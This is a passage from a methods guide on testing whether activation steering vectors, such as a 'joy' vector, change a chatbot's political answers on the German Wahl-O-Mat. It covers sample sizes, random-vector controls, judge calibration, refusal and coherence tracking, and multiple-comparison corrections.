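With ten samples, the test would miss this shift more often than not. It takes about 25 to detect it 80% of the time.

The standard error has to be calculated statement by statement, because treating all 380 answers as draws from one pool makes the shift harder to detect. If the locked answers are split evenly between left and right, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 0.036, and the shift looks like only 0.6 standard errors.

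Dropping the locked statements doesn't help either. The average shift on the remaining four is 0.2, nearly ten times as large, but the standard error grows by the same factor, to 0.11, so the shift is still 1.8 standard errors.

Taking more samples also doesn't make four statements representative of German politics. Even if the tester measured the four changes perfectly and found shifts to the left of 0.5, 0.4, 0 and -0.1, which average 0.2, a 95% confidence interval for policies in general would run from about -0.27 to +0.67.

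### 3. Add items with room to move

The tester should keep the locked items in the report, because users may ask about those topics too, and add items that can show a change. These can include statements from other elections' questionnaires. They can also include free-text tasks, since a model that always opposes a policy can still write about it in many ways.

With an open model, the tester can also read the probabilities that the answers are sampled from. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that sampling can hide real changes in these probabilities.

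Choosing the new items by how much they moved can make noise look like an effect of steering. Suppose 100 candidate statements are all open, the vector has no effect on any of them, and the tester collects ten samples per condition. Noise alone gives each measured difference a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the ten statements with the largest shifts to the left would show an average shift of nearly 0.4. It is safer to choose items by how much the unsteered model's answers vary, then collect fresh samples for both conditions.

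The same applies to choosing the layer and strength of a vector. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made these choices on one set of questions, froze them and measured the effect on another. Across 109 settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, so choosing the settings had barely inflated the result. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had tried far more settings on only 50 prompts, compared with Raj's 68 to 300 questions per behaviour, and their best conceptor score did not hold up on new prompts. Trying a few settings on plenty of data may inflate the result very little, but a tester can confirm this only with new data.

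### When a locked answer is the result

The company might object that this effort is unnecessary. If the chatbot gives the same answer with and without the vector, its users see no difference, so the locked answer is already a result about the product.

This is correct when the product resembles the test. For example, steering won't change a voting tool's answer to a locked statement if the tool displays only "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", always asks in the same words and runs at a fixed steering strength. Adding harder items would then test for effects that the company didn't ask about.

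The objection fails for a chatbot that explains its answers, because the explanation can change while the verdict stays the same. It also fails if the company may later add another change. In the earlier example of a locked statement, one steering vector lowered agreement only from 99.97% to 99.3%, but a second change of the same size would lower it to 88%, and a third to 27%.

Resistance to steering can itself be worth studying. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) tried to move two open models between liberal and conservative viewpoints with prompts and steering vectors, and treated the robustness of a model's positions as part of its "ideological depth". But an answer that doesn't change under steering may reflect a habit instead of a firm position. For example, a model that always agrees with both a statement and its opposite has a habit of answering "agree".

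### 4. Use several strengths in both directions

A test at only one steering strength can't distinguish a political effect from damage to the model. The table shows how three invented steering vectors change a score that runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right).

| Invented vector | Strength -2 | Strength -1 | Strength 0 | Strength +1 | Strength +2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts political answers | -0.30 | -0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.30 | 0.15 |
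| Disrupts the model | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Has no room on the right | -0.30 | -0.28 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.09 |

The first two vectors are indistinguishable at a strength of +2. Their slopes differ, but the second vector's slope of zero, reported alone, would suggest that the vector has no effect. The tester therefore has to report both the slope and the shape of the curve.

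Raj found something like the second pattern in free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, with average scores of 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering.

Pinto required at least five steering strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest and some on each side of the half-effect point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a theory of how a model's output changes as the strength rises, which they checked on eleven models. The target trait usually follows an S-shaped curve. Near zero, the loss in general text prediction grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength makes the loss about four times as large. At extreme strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

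They suggest choosing a strength in two stages. The developer first finds the highest strength at which the output does not clearly degenerate, then looks below it for the strength with the largest effect within a set limit on lost quality. A test of side effects must include the strength the company will use, even if it is lower than the one that shows the largest effect.

Each item also needs its own curve. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes that vectors that work on average can have no effect on some examples and the opposite of the intended effect on others. An average change of zero might therefore hide large changes in opposite directions on two policies.

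Testing every layer as well as every strength takes many runs. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) cut the number of steered runs from 110 to 15 by trying only the three layers where the two sets of training texts were easiest to separate. This kept a median of 97% of the best improvement in multiple-choice tests and worked nearly as well in free text.

### 5. Compare with random vectors, another trait and a prompt

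A vector made of random numbers shows how much of the effect comes from pushing the activations at all, whatever the direction.

The choice of comparison can change which steering direction looks stronger. In an experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with a random vector lowered the outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. Compared with the random vector at the lower strength, the real vector raised the outcome by 23.7 points in one direction and lowered it by 17.8 in the other. Compared with no steering, it raised the outcome by about 17 points and lowered it by about 24.

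One random vector isn't enough, since another might have a different effect. With many, the tester can calculate how often chance matches the real vector:

p = (1 + random vectors with at least as large an effect) / (1 + all random vectors)

When comparing a steering vector with five random vectors, the p-value can't be lower than 0.17, and with twenty it can't be lower than 0.048. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared vectors meant to improve pneumonia diagnosis with 20 random ones. Several of the chosen vectors had effects within or near the range of the random vectors' effects.

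Vectors of equal size can also disrupt a model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead adjusted every vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. Random vectors still had, on average, 26.5% of the effect of the real vector, which was meant to reduce sycophancy.

A steering vector can easily have a larger effect than random vectors, because random vectors are almost unrelated to anything the model represents. Luo and colleagues also tested vectors that partly resembled the real one. Vectors with a cosine similarity to it of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, still had 73% of its effect. So if a joy vector causes a larger political shift than random vectors do, the cause could still be something correlated with joy.

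A vector for an unrelated trait, built in the same way, is a stricter comparison. If a vector for formal language changes the Wahl-O-Mat answers as much as the joy vector does, the company shouldn't conclude that joy has a special link to politics, though it would still need to fix the joy vector's side effect on those answers.

The last comparison is with a plain prompt, such as "Answer cheerfully". If the prompt makes the chatbot as cheerful as the vector does, with less political change, the company may not need the vector. This is a serious alternative because prompts can strongly affect answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, the ideological framing of the prompt explained about 88% to 93% of the variance in 63,700 answers, while the choice of model explained less than 3%.

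Fine-tuned models need different controls. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, and its answers on topics such as criminal justice also moved to the right. They trained another version on balanced answers to the same questions, which shows the effect of fine-tuning on economics without the slant. They also gave the original model five of the training examples in its prompt, which moved its answers in the same direction but much less than fine-tuning did.

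### 6. Check that the vector changes its own target

If the joy vector doesn't make the chatbot more cheerful, an unchanged political score is uninformative. The tester has to check whether the vector has this effect at the same layer, strength and temperature as in the political test.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a simple version of this check. To test a vector for indoor versus outdoor settings, the researchers asked the model to describe its surroundings with one of those two words. Most of their vectors shifted the model's choice as intended, and they marked the failures in their results so that readers can tell which null results are informative.

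A steered model can pass a multiple-choice test because the steering favours certain answer letters, whatever they mean. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". With those labels, steering moved the models toward the target answer by 4.63 points on the paper's scale. When the researchers changed the labels so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the push toward the original letters was still 3.00, but the push toward the intended meaning was -0.33, so the vectors were mostly favouring letters. On another dataset, meaning mattered more than letters, so testers can't assume either result.

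On the Wahl-O-Mat, the equivalent mistake would be a vector that pushes the model towards the word "agree". Reordering the labels and reversing the statements would expose it. Luo and colleagues found a related problem with their vector against sycophancy. In three of four tests, it made models better at correcting users who were wrong but worse with users who were right, as if it made them more likely to contradict people.

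The tester also needs to check that the political test can detect a change in the model's politics. The tester can steer the model with a vector built from left-wing and right-wing texts, or give it a partisan prompt, and see whether the score moves. If it doesn't, the test can't support the claim that steering the model toward joy has no effect on its politics.

### 7. Track refusals, coherence, length and ability

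Steering can change which answers are available to score. Gurgurov and colleagues lost a large share of the Turkish answers when the liberal vector was strong enough. The tester should therefore count refusals as a separate outcome at every steering strength, and repeat the comparison using only the items the model answered in both conditions.

A tester can set a minimum coherence score in advance. Subbiah and colleagues chose steering strengths at which the texts averaged at least 75 out of 100 on a judge's coherence scale. Without such a minimum, incoherent text can be mistaken for an effect of steering. One model in Pinto's study responded increasingly to steering as an agent up to a strength of 30, but the response disappeared at 43 because the text had become incoherent. This produced a large apparent shift of +20.4 in the half-effect point of the fitted curve, whereas a simpler estimate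 gave -3.6. Pinto excluded the result.

Length matters because longer answers have more room to present a second side. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracked the number of tokens at each steering strength and found that some methods made answers modestly longer. If the joy vector turns three sentences into six, a judge might find the new answers more balanced only because they are longer.

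A few answers may never end. Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of matched answers, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one answer in each set kept running past the limit. Removing the whole set keeps the comparison fair, but the results should include the number removed, since the failures may be concentrated in one condition.

The tester should also measure abilities that the product needs. Raj's settings were meant to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On a mathematics test that was not used to select the settings, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 cases.

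Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) suggest in *Don't Lose Focus* that a common type of steering can draw the model's attention away from the few words in the prompt that matter most, and that the effect grows with the steering strength. A chatbot whose attention is drawn away from a party's programme may describe it wrongly, and a test could record that error as bias against the party.

### 8. Hide the condition and calibrate the judge on tone

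A judge that knows which answers came from the steered model may look harder for slant in them. The tester should remove the labels, mix the steered and unsteered answers, and start a new conversation for each answer to be judged. Even then, if steering makes the answers cheerful, a judge that notices the style can tell which ones were steered.

Tam found that steering can change a model's tone as well as its stance, so style is a greater problem in tests of steered models than in ordinary comparisons. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that language models can rely too much on a text's sentiment when they judge its stance. A language model used as a judge might therefore classify a warm description of a welfare programme as support for it.

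The tester can use calibration texts to measure how much tone alone changes the judge's political scores. The tester takes texts with a known stance and rewrites them in a cheerful, angry or formal tone without changing the position. People from both political sides confirm that the stance is the same, and then the judge scores both versions. Suppose the judge places the cheerful versions 0.12 further left than the originals, and the joy vector appears to move the chatbot's answers 0.15 to the left. Then only about 0.03 of that shift is likely to be political. Subtracting 0.12 is reasonable only if the judge's error is similar across topics and stances. Otherwise the tester needs a better rubric or another judge.

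Luo, Liang and Xuan's judge failed calibration. They had required an F1 score of at least 0.80 against human raters, but the judge scored 0.56. They based their main free-text result on the human ratings and treated the judge's scores as descriptive only.

Changing a model's tone can also change what it says, and a tester shouldn't mistake this for a judging error. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. On prompts that expressed dangerous delusions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.58 for pushing back, while the original scored 0.74. If the judge passes the calibration test and the cheerful chatbot's score still changes, the difference is more likely to come from the model.

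### 9. Score policies, parties and free text separately

One combined political score would hide where a change occurred. Barmettler found with Swiss referenda that a model's position on one instrument can fail to predict its position on another, and Zhang's ideology vectors had different effects on different political tasks.

The ranking of parties is especially insensitive to changes in the model's answers. Suppose steering moves five of the model's Wahl-O-Mat answers from neutral to either the left-wing option or the right-wing one. Both left-wing parties take the left-wing side on all five statements, the right-wing party takes the right-wing side on all five, and the centre party takes the left-wing side on two and the right-wing side on three. The table shows each party's points out of 76.

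| Party | Steered left | Unsteered | Steered right | Rank in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing party A | 61 | 56 | 51 | 1 |
| Left-wing party B | 57 | 52 | 47 | 2 |
| Centre party | 41 | 42 | 43 | 3 |
| Right-wing party | 23 | 28 | 33 | 4 |

The gap between the first and last parties grows from 18 points to 38 as the steering changes from right to left, but the order of the parties never changes.

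A tester can work out in advance whether the parties' ranking could change. Completely reversing one answer changes the gap between two opposed parties by 4 points, so with only four open statements, the gap can change by at most 16 points. The shift of 0.2 in the earlier example would change it by about 3 points on average, so the ranking would change only if two parties were nearly tied. Each party's points are therefore more informative than its rank.

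A test that collects free text needs a scale for scoring it. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), judges from different developers than the tested models placed each text on a five-point scale between two opposing positions, with a separate label for refusals. The tested models refused 5% of prompts built from templates and 2% of prompts written by a language model, apparently because the templates were more leading. A tester who used one kind of prompt before steering and the other kind after could mistake that difference for an effect of the steering vector.

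### 10. Correct for the number of comparisons

Hollbeck and colleagues tested 84 steered conditions. If steering had no effect in any of them, one test per condition at the usual 5% level would still produce about four false positives (84 × 0.05 = 4.2). Testing each of the 38 statements separately in every condition would produce about 160.

Holm's method is a common correction for multiple comparisons. With 84 tests, the tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/84, or about 0.0006, the next with 0.05/83, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction can change a conclusion. At one of the weaker steering strengths in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% confidence intervals for both steering directions excluded zero, but the corrected p-values were 0.055, just above the 0.05 cutoff.

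Running fewer tests is often better than correcting for many. If the 84 conditions were twelve vectors at seven strengths each, the tester could run one test per vector, on the slope across its strengths. The strictest threshold would then be 0.05/12, or about 0.004. This also makes the random-vector comparison feasible, because a p-value of 0.004 takes about 240 random vectors, while 0.0006 would take 1,679.

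Corrections protect against false claims of change, but the company wants to claim that little has changed. To support that claim, the whole confidence interval has to lie within the limit of 5 percentage points. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small or noisy test would almost always produce one.

In the example with four open statements, that requirement is too easy to meet. With ten samples per statement, the interval for the overall change runs from about -0.2 to 4.4 percentage points. The company could truthfully report a change of less than 5 points even though its chatbot's answers on four policies had moved by 20 points each. The limit should therefore apply to each open statement separately. Even if a statement showed no change, narrowing its interval to 5 points on either side would take about 770 samples in each condition, which is feasible for short answers to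 four statements from an open model.
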